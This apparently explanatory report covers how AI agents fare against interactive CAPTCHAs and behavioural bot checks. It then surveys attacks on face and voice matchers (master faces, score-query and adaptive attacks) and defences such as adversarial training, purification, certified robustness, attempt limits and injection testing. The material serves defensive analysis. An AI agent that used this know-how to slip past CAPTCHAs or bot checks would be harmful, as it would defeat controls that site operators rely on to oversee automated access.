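GPT-5.2's 5.9% solve rate probably rests on few puzzles. Its scores on individual puzzle families are all multiples of 20%, which suggests that it attempted five puzzles from each, or 135 in all, and solved eight. With a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as about 11%. Even at 5.9%, an agent with ten independent attempts would get in 46% of the time, so the site would still have to limit attempts.

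The time and money that agents need may protect the puzzles more than difficulty does. People took 31 seconds on average, while agents using the most reasoning took between 16 and 77 minutes per complex puzzle. GPT-5.2's attempts cost $3,122, or about $390 per success if there were eight. A short time limit would have stopped many of these attempts. More reasoning also did little for accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash passed 0.6% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting and 3.2% at its highest.

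Zhang and colleagues attribute the agents' failure on the moving dots mainly to the moving background, because the agents did better when it was removed and the questions, answers and web page stayed the same. The agents worked from screenshots, so their scores depend on what they get to see as well as on what their models can recognise. The researchers describe the gap as a property of current agents and do not claim it is permanent.

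The newest models in these tests of interactive CAPTCHAs are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon appear to have no published scores on the tests, and progress on sliders and bingo cards suggests that the older models' failures do not reliably predict how these newer models would perform. The Claude failure that Schneier relays is a single case, so it does not show how often advanced models still fail simple puzzles.

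### Scoring how the visitor behaves

A site can also judge how visitors reach an answer. Behavioural scoring measures things like the path, speed and timing of a pointer or finger and the order of actions, and checks whether those actions could have produced the answer. Like a biometric check, it then compares the evidence with a rule or threshold, and it can make the same two kinds of error, accepting a bot or rejecting a person.

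Song and colleagues tested this on eight of their ten families. In the ordinary version, an agent passed if its final answer was right. In the stricter version, its recorded actions also had to be consistent with solving the puzzle. Depending on the task, the test checked for a continuous movement, a legal sequence of steps or repeats of the same mistake. The table shows the five strongest agents.

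| Model | Answer only | Answer and record of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 51.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.6% | 5.0% |

If the agents found the right answer equally often in both versions, the checks rejected about 73% of Claude Opus 4.6's correct answers, 60% of GPT-5.4's and 37% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. These are estimates because the agents took the two versions separately. The agent that was best at finding answers was not the best at passing the checks, so the checks measure something besides the ability to find answers.

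The lack of results for people matters even more here than for the harder puzzles. If the checks caught 73% of agents and wrongly rejected 5% of people, a site with 100 agents among its 10,000 visitors would stop 73 agents and 495 people, or nearly seven people for every agent. People who use a keyboard instead of a mouse, or whose hands shake, may also produce unusual records, so the errors could fall mainly on disabled users.

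Song and colleagues say that their checks do not reproduce the full bot detection of a commercial service, so the rates do not show how well such a service would do. The checks were also new to the agents. Like a perturbation, a behavioural rule can become less effective over time, because operators have a reason to change bots that fail it.

Many AI agents now operate web pages for their users. A shop may want to admit an agent that is buying something for a customer but reject one that is opening accounts in bulk. A CAPTCHA that worked perfectly would stop both because both are programs, so the shop would need other evidence, such as a signed proof, to tell them apart.

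## Which defences make the classifier itself harder to fool?

Adversarial training, which trains a matcher on altered examples, is the best-established way to make it harder to fool, but the matcher then makes more mistakes on genuine users. Detecting altered inputs and cleaning them before matching affect genuine users less. Both work well against attackers who ignore the defence and less well against attackers who plan for it. Certification can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the matcher's decision, but a pair of printed glasses changes the image by far more than that.

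### Adversarial training

To train a network adversarially, a developer alters each training photograph so that it fools the network as it currently stands, then adjusts the network to give the right answer anyway. For a face matcher, *RobFR* expresses the aim as

min over w of the average over i of [ max over dᵢ of L(f(xᵢ + dᵢ), yᵢ) ], with no value in dᵢ larger than ε.

Here xᵢ is a training photograph, yᵢ the person it shows and dᵢ the change made to it. The network f has weights w, and the loss L grows as the network's answers get worse. The inner "max" is the attacker's search for the most damaging change within the limit, and the outer "min" is the developer's search for weights for which even that change does little harm. Training alternates between the two. The researchers used nine rounds of changes on each photograph, so each adjustment of the weights took about ten times as much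 computation as in ordinary training.

They then measured the smallest change to the image that let an attacker with full knowledge of the matcher succeed. The table gives the median for one standard attack, measured as the largest change to any pixel on the 255-step scale.

| Matcher | Accuracy on unaltered pairs | Change needed for evasion | Change needed for induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 undefended matchers | 98.2–99.7% | 1.06–1.78 steps | 0.77–1.41 steps |
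| Standard adversarial training | 91.3% | 10.34 steps | 10.23 steps |
| TRADES, a variant that balances accuracy against robustness | 91.0% | 10.59 steps | 10.30 steps |
| ArcFace with adversarial training | 87.7% | 9.89 steps | 11.42 steps |

After adversarial training, an attacker needed a change more than five times as large to fool the network. The training protected about equally against evasion and induction, although it used only evasion attacks, which make the network misidentify a face. This is probably because the training makes the embedding less sensitive to small changes in general.

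This also makes the matcher reject more genuine users. At 91.3% accuracy, it got 8.7% of comparisons wrong. If errors were equally common for both kinds of pair, it rejected about one in 11 genuine pairs and accepted about one in 11 pairs of strangers. NIST's guidelines allow at most one false match in 10,000, and a matcher with a threshold high enough to meet that limit would reject many more genuine users. Kilany and Mahfouz attribute the loss of accuracy to distorted embeddings and report that newer methods reduce it.

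One such method comes from a related task, recognising a place from a photograph, which also works by comparing embeddings. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) reports that after three passes through the training data, plain adversarial training had lowered two models' accuracy on unaltered photographs by 9.5 and 6.9 percentage points, while the new method had lowered it by 2.2 and 1.4 points. With the loss limited to five points, the new method found the right place for 47.3% and 55.3% of altered photographs, while plain adversarial training produced no usable model. Plain training eventually did slightly better under attack, but it lost about three times as much accuracy on unaltered photographs. If the method works as well on faces, much of the loss in *RobFR* may be avoidable.

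Adversarial training also protects best against the kind and size of change it used. *RobFR* trained its matchers against changes with a limit on each pixel value. When it measured the overall size of the change instead (the square root of the sum of squares), an evader needed a change only 2.6 to 4.1 times as large as against undefended matchers. Larger changes remain a problem even when training covers a range of sizes. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), a network trained this way classified 94.2% of small pictures of everyday objects correctly. Its accuracy fell to 69.4% when an attacker could change each value by up to four steps and to 48.3% at eight steps, and printed glasses change some pixels by far more than that.

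### Detecting altered inputs

A detector looks for signs that someone has altered an input, so that the system can refuse it. Some detectors learn from altered and unaltered samples. Others look for inconsistency, as Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, did with voices. They compared each recording with the account holder's record, processed the recording to weaken any perturbation, and compared it again. Processing barely changes the score of ordinary speech but removes much of a perturbation's effect, so a large change in the score suggests an attack. (The pretrained speech models that did well in ASVspoof 5 look for something different, traces of a synthetic voice.)

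At a setting that flagged 1% of unaltered recordings, the best version caught 96.6% of altered ones. A detector like this is much more useful when attacks are common than when they are rare. Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 login attempts, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of genuine attempts. It catches 95 attacks and flags 9,999 genuine attempts, so fewer than one in 100 of its 10,094 alarms is a real attack.

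| Attacks per million attempts | Attacks caught | Genuine users flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 50,000 | 47,500 | 9,500 | 83% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would leave the bank in the first row with about 100 false alarms alongside the 95 real ones. Catching more attacks would hardly help, since even a detector that caught all 100 would still raise 9,999 false alarms at the 1% rate. A good face matcher already wrongly rejects about 1% of genuine users, so refusing everyone flagged at that rate would nearly double the number turned away.

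Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017) argue in *When Not to Classify* that refusing to classify is often the right response. If the attacker supplied the image and is the only person who receives the answer, classifying it correctly helps nobody. This is the case at a login, and they add that a well-designed biometric system already rejects samples that are merely unusual.

The argument is weaker for evasion, because rejecting the image still leaves a person on a watchlist unidentified. Detection helps against evasion only if staff respond to the alarm. The voice test provides little evidence about evasion because all of its attacks were impersonation attempts. The score comparison should also detect evasion, since processing would raise an evader's score and lower an impostor's, but the result covers only impostors.

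Detectors also tend to overfit to known perturbations, which Kilany and Mahfouz describe as a continuing problem. They report that many early face detectors worked only for a small, fixed set of people.

Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof by the computer scientist Florian Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly. Suppose a classifier with a detector either flagged or correctly labelled every input altered by up to 2r. Someone could then classify an input altered by up to r by searching everything within r of it for an input that the detector does not flag, and using that input's label. The search would always succeed, because the unaltered original is within range (assuming that the detector does not flag it). Any input it finds lies within 2r of the original, so its label is correct. The search would be far too slow to run, but it means that a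 fully reliable detector would amount to a robust classifier, which researchers have struggled to build for years.

### Cleaning inputs before matching

Purification processes an input to remove any perturbation before the matcher receives it. The matcher stays the same, so an operator can add purification to a product it cannot retrain. Simple versions compress an image, round its pixel values or resize it at random.

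In *RobFR*, simple versions of random resizing, compression and pixel rounding barely affected ordinary accuracy, which stayed at 99.4% to 99.6%. Random resizing protected best, raising the median change an attacker needed to 4.56 steps for evasion and 4.77 for induction. Compression raised it to 2.77 and 2.23. Rounding pixel values raised it to 2.00 for evasion, but induction took 1.12 steps, no more than it took against some undefended matchers. Against a stronger attack that minimised the overall size of the change, compression gave no clear benefit for evasion or induction.

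More advanced purifiers use a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data step by step. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the purifier first adds random noise to the input, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise. A perturbation depends on exact values, so enough noise usually disrupts it, while the main content survives. Stronger perturbations need more noise. The paper's own version adds noise gradually and stops when the embedding stabilises, to avoid damaging the input more than necessary.

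Bai and colleagues tested which part of this process is responsible for its effect. Their voice verifier had an equal error rate of 1.25% on unaltered recordings and 69.35% on recordings with an impersonation perturbation.

| Processing of the recording | Error, unaltered | Error, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% |
| Noise, then diffusion model | 2.90% | 3.85% |
| Noise only | 2.80% | 4.05% |

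Adding noise alone was almost as effective as the full diffusion process and took about a tenth of the computing time, so the researchers trained a small network to choose the noise for each recording. This kept the error rate under attack at 4.45% and raised the rate on unaltered recordings to only 1.75%. At the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent, the system would reject 175 of every 10,000 genuine callers, compared with 125 without the defence and 290 with full diffusion.

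Earlier work on voices found the same conflict. *Scalable Ensemble-based Detection Method against Adversarial Attacks for speaker verification* (2023) compared filters, added noise, denoisers and speech generators. None both removed the attack and kept the error on genuine speech low. Results also depend on what the defender knows about the attack. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) considered defenders with little, some or good knowledge of how the attacker made the perturbation, and all three could reduce its effect.

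Kilany and Mahfouz describe FaceGuard, a face recognition system that purifies only the inputs its detector flags. A false alarm then reduces the quality of a genuine user's image instead of causing a refusal, but a perturbation that the detector misses reaches the matcher intact.

Purification may defend better against induction than against evasion, because noise removes some of the information that identifies a person, and the lower scores help an evader. The experiments by Bai and colleagues involved only impersonation, so they don't test this.

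### Defences that attackers know about

In the tests above, Bai and colleagues computed the perturbations against the verifier alone, assuming an attacker who knew everything about the verifier and nothing about the purifier. They then ran adaptive attacks, in which the attacker also knew the purifier and optimised the perturbation against both together. The table shows the equal error rates, all for the same type of attack with the same number of steps.

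| Defence | No attack | Attacker unaware of the defence | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random noise | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% |
| Learned noise, simple version | 4.30% | 6.70% | 53.30% |
| Noise, then diffusion model | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| Learned noise, one step | 1.75% | 4.45% | 11.15% |
| Learned noise, two steps | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% |

Fixed random noise looked like the best defence in the ordinary test but was one of the worst in the adaptive test, so a bank that relied on the ordinary test would have chosen a defence that an informed attacker could largely defeat. The other three kept error rates to 9% to 11%, compared with 69% with no defence, but this was still about seven to nine times the verifier's error rate on unaltered speech.

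Many of the perturbations designed to beat a defence failed when the researchers removed it. Those designed to beat fixed random noise produced an error of only 2.40% on the undefended verifier. Requiring a match both with and without the defence might therefore stop some of these attacks, but an attacker who learned of the second check could optimise against both. The researchers did not test this two-check system.

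Many published defences failed in the same way. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. A white-box attack calculates how a classifier's score responds to a tiny change in each input value. Some defences make that calculation useless, which hides the classifier's weakness without removing it. Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined such defences in 2018.

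Rounding pixel values can make a defence look stronger than it is. Suppose a system rounds every value to the nearest multiple of 32. Values of 100 and 101 both become 96, so an attack that relies on the effect of tiny changes has no direction to follow and fails. But changing 111 to 113 moves the rounded value from 96 to 128, so small changes can still have a large effect. The 2018 study replaced steps like this rounding with a smooth approximation when calculating the attack's direction, and several defences then failed.

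In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues designed a separate attack for each of 13 published defences and got past all of them. They recommended that anyone proposing a defence should test it with attacks designed for it. Vassilev and colleagues agree, but say researchers often don't do this well enough because breaking one's own defence is difficult and slow. They add that papers use different assumptions and methods, so their results are often impossible to compare.

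A retest can also use larger changes than a defence assumed. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) retested adversarially trained face matchers and one with certified robustness, and notes that a successful attack made changes far larger than the usual limits. A matcher can resist small changes as intended and still accept the wrong face after a larger one.

Even a careful adaptive test covers only the attacks that someone has thought of, which is why some researchers try to prove robustness instead.

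### Certified robustness

A certificate gives a radius around an input within which no change can alter the verdict. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that the share of inputs a system both classifies correctly and can certify is a lower bound on its robust accuracy, while testing with attacks gives an upper bound. If a system correctly classifies and certifies 40% of its inputs, and still gets 70% right under the best known attacks, its robust accuracy is between 40% and 70%.

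The most widely used method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) put on a firm footing. The system makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each and classifies them all. Its verdict is the most common answer. Let pA be the probability of the most common answer under noise, pB the probability of the second most common, and s the standard deviation of the noise. The verdict cannot change for any perturbation smaller than

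R = (s/2)(z(pA) − z(pB)),

where z(p) is the inverse of the normal distribution, the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The limit applies to the overall size of the perturbation, not to the change in each value.

With s = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, z(pA) is 1.28 and z(pB) is −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. If the two probabilities were closer together, at 0.6 and 0.4, the radius would fall to about 0.13.

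The formula works because a small change to the input can only shift the cloud of noisy copies slightly. If 90% of the copies get one answer, a slight shift leaves that answer in the majority. More noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities, but it also lowers the network's confidence, which shrinks the radius and causes more errors on genuine samples. The system also has to classify many copies for each login.

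In practice, randomized smoothing estimates pA cautiously from the copies. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains that the usual method abstains when this estimate is below 0.5. If it abstains at login, a genuine user has to try again or use another method.

A matcher compares embeddings instead of choosing from a list of answers, so it needs a different version. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) averages the embeddings of the noisy copies. If each embedding has length 1, a change of size r in the input can move the average by at most

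r × √(2/π) / s.

With s = 0.5, that is about 1.6r. The similarity score here is the dot product with a stored record of length 1, so it can also move by at most 1.6r. Dividing the gap between a sample's score and the threshold by 1.6 gives the sample's certified radius. The table applies this to a threshold of 0.70.

| Sample | Score | Distance from threshold | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
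| Customer, good photograph | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Customer, poor light | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Stranger who looks similar | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Unrelated stranger | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.44 |

A certificate for a stranger's sample protects against induction, and one for a customer's sample protects against evasion. The mathematics is the same for both, but the protection depends on how far the sample starts from the threshold. An unrelated stranger would need a large change to pass as the customer, whereas a tiny change could make the system reject a customer photographed in poor light. Noise tends to lower genuine scores, so customers' margins in a real system would probably be smaller than the table assumes.

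Researchers have begun to certify voice systems. In *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* (2025), Korzh, Karimov and colleagues adapted smoothing to several speaker recognition models and tested them on VoxCeleb, a large collection of speech from online videos. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems* (2021) found that smoothing also worked well against attacks that limit the change to each individual value, although the certificate does not cover them.

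For audio, a developer can add the noise to the sound wave or to the features that a network computes from it, and the certificate applies only to the version that received the noise. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) warns that certificates for features can look better even though they guarantee something different. A radius in feature space does not directly measure how much an attacker can alter a recording without changing the classifier's decision.

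### Why a certified radius says little about glasses

A colour face image of 112 by 112 pixels, the size used in *RobFR*, contains 37,632 values. If they run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 allows every value to change at once by about 0.003, less than one step on the 255-step scale. This is still useful against invisible perturbations, because the median changes that fooled undefended matchers in *RobFR* were about 0.3 to 0.65 by the same measure on an image of this size.

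The certified radius is too small to cover visible changes such as patterned eyeglass frames. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 is a change of size 1, which already exceeds it. Frames that cover 6% of the image, like those in the 2016 experiment by Sharif and colleagues, affect about 2,260 values. If the pattern shifts each value by half the full range, the size of the change is 0.5 × √2,260, or about 24, which is 37 times the certified radius. Make-up and stickers also exceed the radius, because they change a small area a lot.

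The certificate measures how much the pixel values change, not whether a person would still recognise the face. Switching on a lamp can change those values more than the glasses do without making the face harder to recognise. Certificates could cover such changes directly, but Oseledets, Tsymboi and colleagues (2024), in *General Lipschitz*, explain that these are harder to construct, even for blurring, shifting or a change of brightness. Glasses are harder to describe mathematically than any of these because they can carry any pattern.

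A larger radius is not realistic either. To reach 24 with the same probabilities, s would have to be about 19, and because pixel values run only from 0 to 1, that much noise would leave no face visible.

### NIST's view of the limits

Vassilev and colleagues name three approaches that have held up against strong attacks: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Formal verification uses a program to check mathematically whether any input within a given range would change the network's verdict. Unlike randomised smoothing, it requires no noise, but it is slow. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites a proof that complete verification of a common type of network is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case as the network grows. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the technique has not scaled to the large models now in use because it takes too much computation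 and the tools support only a limited range of operations.

The compressed networks that run on phones store weights with fewer digits to save memory and power. This compression can amplify errors and make a network easier to fool, so a developer who tests a defended face matcher on a server also needs to test the phone version.

All three approaches trade accuracy for robustness and require more computation. Vassilev and colleagues say that building models that both resist evasion and stay accurate is an open problem, and that usually no single trade-off is mathematically best. They recommend comparing defences on both measures and discarding any that another defence beats on both.

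Applied to the *RobFR* results, this rule eliminates an adversarially trained version of CosFace, another face matcher. That version had 86.2% accuracy, and attacks on it needed changes of 9.83 steps for evasion and 10.02 for induction. Standard adversarial training did better on all three counts. The rule doesn't settle the choice between standard adversarial training and an undefended matcher, because the first is harder to fool and the second makes fewer mistakes. A bank has to weigh the attacks it expects against the genuine customers it would turn away.

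## What can the rest of the system do when the classifier can be fooled?

Operators can add safeguards that still work when a matcher makes a mistake. Most of these hinder induction, but few do much against evasion. A second factor, such as a registered phone, adds the most protection to a login, because an impostor who fools the matcher still needs the victim's phone. A watchlist operator can't ask for a second factor, and so relies mainly on human review and the choice of threshold.

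| Measure | Against induction | Against evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | Helps, but less against a prepared attacker | Makes evasion easier |
| Attempt limits | Help | No effect |
| Withholding scores | Helps if the attack needs them | Helps if the attack needs them |
| Control of the capture device | Stops injected images, not worn patterns | The same |
| Second factor | Helps most | No effect |
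| Human review | Helps if the case reaches a reviewer | Helps if the case reaches a reviewer |
| Signed proofs instead of puzzles | Leave no puzzle-solving to judge | The same |

### Strict thresholds

Raising the threshold makes false matches between ordinary strangers rarer, but an attacker with a prepared image may still pass. In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) attacked three openly available face matchers set to a false match rate of one in a million, 100 times stricter than NIST's limit for logins. Their black-box attacks passed as the enrolled person in 32.63%, about 85% and 89.27% of cases, depending on the matcher.

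They also tested a commercial face-comparison service, which rates each pair of pictures from 0 to 100. The table compares their method with an earlier one on one collection of photographs, with the same number of queries for each method.

| Service's threshold | Earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (default) | 21.13% | 99.90% |
| 90 | 9.27% | 99.83% |
| 99 (recommended for police use) | 0.33% | 92.80% |

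On two other collections, the new method succeeded in 95.24% and 96.87% of cases at a threshold of 99. An operator who had tested that threshold only against the earlier method would have thought the service was nearly safe.

The attacker in this study can submit up to 100 pictures for comparison with the victim's record and see each score, whereas a login screen normally shows only whether the attempt succeeded. The attacker also sends image files straight to the service, without going through a camera or spoof detection. The results therefore apply to a service that exposes its scores to outsiders or dishonest staff. They don't show that someone could unlock a phone this way, and Kim and colleagues did not attack any live deployment.

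The one-in-a-million thresholds for the open matchers are estimates. Kim and colleagues drew 4,096 people at random, which gives about 8.4 million pairs of strangers, so only about eight false matches determine the threshold in each draw. They averaged over 1,000 such draws. At looser settings, which they could check directly, this method often gave thresholds at least as strict as the usual ones, so it probably did not exaggerate the attack's success.

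A stricter threshold also turns away more genuine users. NIST's rules for identity proofing, the check made when someone opens an account, allow at most one such false non-match in 100, with the same limit on false matches as the login rules. Error rates for any demographic group may be at most 25% higher than for the population as a whole. A system that wrongly rejects 0.6% of all genuine applicants, for example, may wrongly reject at most 0.75% of those in any one group.

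### Attempt limits

If each try has a chance p of a false match and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.0001 and n = 30, that is 0.2996%, or about one account in 330. NIST allows five consecutive failures at a biometric login, or ten if the system has good spoof detection. Each further try requires a wait of at least 30 seconds, up to the overall limit of 50 or 100 tries. Random impostors who used up those limits would get into about 0.5% or 1% of accounts, respectively.

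An attacker can do better with master faces, each of which matches many people. Paik and Hwang (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, found that these faces beat random photographs against modern matchers when the attacker can buy access to the commercial service that the target system uses. Earlier tests had suggested they were no better. The attacker needs no picture of the victim and learns only whether each login attempt succeeded. The table gives the share of people matched by a small set of these faces at a false match rate of one in 10,000, with two figures in each cell for two collections of photographs.

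| Tries | Random photographs (estimate) | Master faces, open matcher | Master faces, commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.44%, 0.45% | 0.14%, 0.16% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.55%, 0.79% | 0.20%, 0.33% |
| 30 | 0.30% | 1.69%, 2.20% | 0.82%, 1.04% |

Master faces were 2.03 to 8.17 times as likely to succeed as the random photographs that Paik and Hwang actually tried. The 8.17 came from a test with five tries. An eightfold rise at 30 tries would mean getting into about 2.4% of accounts, but the highest rate in the table is 2.20%. On the commercial service, master faces were never more than about three times as likely to succeed as random photographs.

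A stricter threshold still helps. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, the success rates for 30 tries fell to between 0.11% and 0.29%, seven or eight times lower than in the table. Paik and Hwang report increases of 1.75 to 9.5 times over random photographs at this setting, but some of these are based on very few matches. One success rate of 0.040% means about four matches among 10,572 people.

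Master faces work better when the attacker knows which service a system uses. Those made with a different network matched 0.47% and 0.57% of people on the commercial service in 30 tries, roughly half as many as those made for that service. Paik and Hwang therefore urge caution about revealing which service a system uses. This conflicts with privacy rules, which often require a company to tell users who else handles their face data. Like Kim and colleagues, they submitted digital images, and leave open how well the faces would work in front of a camera.

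NIST's limits apply to each account, so an attacker can spread tries over many. With five tries on each of 10,000 accounts, they would get into about five using random photographs, or about 14 using the master faces at the commercial service's lower rate. No account would show more than five failures, so an operator has to count failures across accounts, by device or network, to notice the attack. An account's failure count also normally restarts when its owner logs in, so the operator should track its total failures over a longer period too.

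A door that admits anyone on file is more exposed. If r is the chance of matching one person in a given number of tries, the chance of matching at least one of N people is 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ, assuming the matches are independent. At the rates Paik and Hwang measured for the commercial service, five tries against 1,000 people on file would open the door about 39% of the time with random photographs and about 76% with master faces. NIST limits false matches in identity-proofing searches to one search in 1,000. To meet that limit, a system with 1,000 records would need a false match rate of about one in a million for each comparison.

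Prepared fakes can change the calculation even more, because an attempt limit that seems safe against strangers may be far too high against someone with a good mask. NIST recommends that login systems accept fewer than 7% of impostors' presentation attacks. If a fake had a 7% chance on each try and the tries were independent, at least one of ten tries would succeed 52% of the time. But a mask that fails once is likely to fail again, so the tries are probably not independent and the true figure should be lower.

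Attempt limits do nothing against evasion, since an evader wants to be rejected. They also let anyone lock the owner out by failing repeatedly on purpose. NIST suggests lengthening the wait between tries, from 30 seconds up to an hour, or checking the network address and timing of requests. It also suggests a bot-detection challenge before each login, which brings back the problems of CAPTCHAs.

### Withholding scores

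An attacker who can see the classifier's scores can tell whether each attempt came closer to succeeding, so hiding the scores hinders both evasion and induction. It does not stop transfer attacks, or master faces, which the attacker prepares on a separately bought account.

Kim and colleagues point out that dishonest staff can still see scores that are hidden from customers. Limiting the number of scored comparisons could help. At the commercial service's strictest threshold, their method rarely succeeded with few queries, and its success rate rose sharply only after about 50. At the two looser thresholds, the success rate approached 100% with 60 queries. A strict threshold combined with a low limit on scored queries therefore protects better than either does alone.

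The attack also relies on different face matchers arranging people's faces in similar ways. Against two matchers trained to behave differently, its success rate fell to 41.33% for one that spread the embeddings more evenly and to 0.13% for one that ranked similarities less like the openly available matchers do. In both tests, the attacker kept using the same substitute network. An attacker who knew about the change might choose a better substitute, and many defences have failed once attackers planned for them.

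Paik and Hwang suggest that commercial services add random noise to their scores. They did not test this defense, but they think their attack did worse on the commercial service than on the open matchers because of errors in estimating similarity from the service's scores. Noise would also make the service slightly less accurate for honest customers.

### Control of the capture device

Checks on the capture device target injection attacks. Kévin Carta, whose laboratory tests biometric systems, says in Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* that good liveness checks easily detect a screen held up to the camera, so attackers have a reason to bypass the camera. They can use injected data for either evasion or induction.

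Injection attacks also scale better than presentation attacks. According to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, experts at the European Association for Biometrics regard presentation attacks as manual and small in scale, whereas an attacker who can insert data once can do so many times. A supervised border gate is hard to fool with a mask but may be vulnerable to injection if it sends images over a network.

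At login, NIST recommends but does not require that the verifier check the sensor and the device. If a central server does the comparison, however, NIST requires the system to authenticate the sensor or device before capturing the sample and to send the data over a protected channel. NIST recommends comparing on the user's own device instead, because an attack on a central server can affect many more people.

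The rules for opening an account remotely are stricter. The provider must use technical controls that make it more likely that the images come from a real camera, such as checks for a virtual camera or a device whose built-in protections the user has removed. It must also examine every image and video for signs of forgery, measure how often its software misses known fakes, and give those figures on request to organisations that rely on the service. NIST recommends signed evidence from the device but does not require it. It warns that spoof detection makes injection harder but cannot stop every case.

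None of this stops someone who wears a printed pattern in front of a genuine camera, because the camera is working properly and the data is exactly what it captured.

### Testing for injection

Laboratories in Europe test against CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection*. The European standards body approved it in October 2024 for provisional use, with an initial life of three years. Sweden's standards institute lists an edition approved in February 2026. This is probably the Swedish publication of the same text and not a revision, since it is marked as the first edition and has 37 pages, like the original.

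The specification covers both the false data and the means of inserting it. A laboratory also has to check that the system accepts genuine users, so a product can't pass by rejecting everyone. The specification does not cover evaluating cryptographic mechanisms such as secure chips, so a pass does not show that the signature proving a camera genuine is secure. It also leaves out fakes that a system rejects for poor image quality.

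Each attack receives a weight based on the time and expertise it takes, and a test level covers all attacks up to a certain total weight. In Biometric Update's sponsored article *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), David Yambay of the testing company iBeta explains that an attack's weight can fall as tools improve. The attack may then move to a lower test level, and an old certificate could overstate a product's protection. The laboratory judges whether the whole system stops the attack, whichever part is responsible.

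Burt (2026), in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, reports that one company's product blocked every attack in a laboratory test. If a product blocked all of 100 attempts, the true success rate of attacks could still be about 3%, and the result would apply only to the attacks that the laboratory tried.

An international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, is due in 2027. It shares its title, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, and almost all of its scope with the European text, and was still a working draft in mid-2026. According to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*, ISO formed a joint group of security and biometrics specialists to write it because injection concerns both fields. The group is discussing a minimum list of attack methods that every laboratory would use, which would make results easier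 to compare.

Qualified trust service providers, which issue legally recognised electronic signatures and certificates in the EU, have until the end of 2026 to complete biometric tests, as Singal (2026) reports in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*. The tests cover presentation attacks, injection attacks and the matcher's performance.

### A second factor

NIST requires a physical authenticator alongside biometrics at login, partly because anyone can photograph a face, and a user cannot replace it as easily as a stolen password. NIST bars voice comparison at login altogether.

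In the example of 10,000 accounts, the attacker got into about 14 but could not know in advance which ones. If each account also required its owner's registered phone, the attacker would have to steal or take over phones before finding out which owners the master faces match. This turns a large attack into a targeted one, in which the attacker steals a particular person's phone and then fools the matcher. The matcher has to resist only the few attackers who already control an owner's phone.

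Second factors differ in how well they resist phishing. A fraudulent website can ask a user for a six-digit code and pass it on to the real site within seconds. NIST counts only cryptographic authenticators as phishing-resistant, because they tie the login to the genuine website or connection.

A new applicant has no registered phone yet, so a second factor can't protect account opening in the same way, and NIST requires other evidence at that stage. The provider must notify the applicant at a confirmed address or phone number and explain how to dispute the application. If the provider took that address from an independent record, the message reaches the victim of an impersonation. NIST also recommends checking whether a phone number has recently moved to another device, and recognising devices that enrol repeatedly. Recognising repeat devices hinders evasion as well, because someone who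 alters their face to enrol twice may still use the same phone.

### Human review

People sometimes spot false matches that the software accepts. The faces that Kim and colleagues generated did not look like their victims, although some got higher match scores than a second genuine photograph of the victim. The master faces that Paik and Hwang show looked like white men but matched women and people of other ethnic groups. A reviewer who saw both pictures would probably reject many of these matches, though neither study tested this.

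Such cases are difficult to get to a reviewer because systems usually refer attempts with doubtful scores, and a successful induction attack can produce an excellent score. An operator could check a random sample of accepted attempts, but reviewing 1% of a million logins would take 10,000 comparisons and catch only about 1% of false acceptances. Review is more practical when someone opens an account or applies for a passport, because these events are rare and have lasting consequences.

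A reviewer can notice that someone is wearing an unusual pattern to evade recognition, but only if a guard or a spoof detector flags them. If the altered face just fails to match a watchlist, the system raises no alarm to review.

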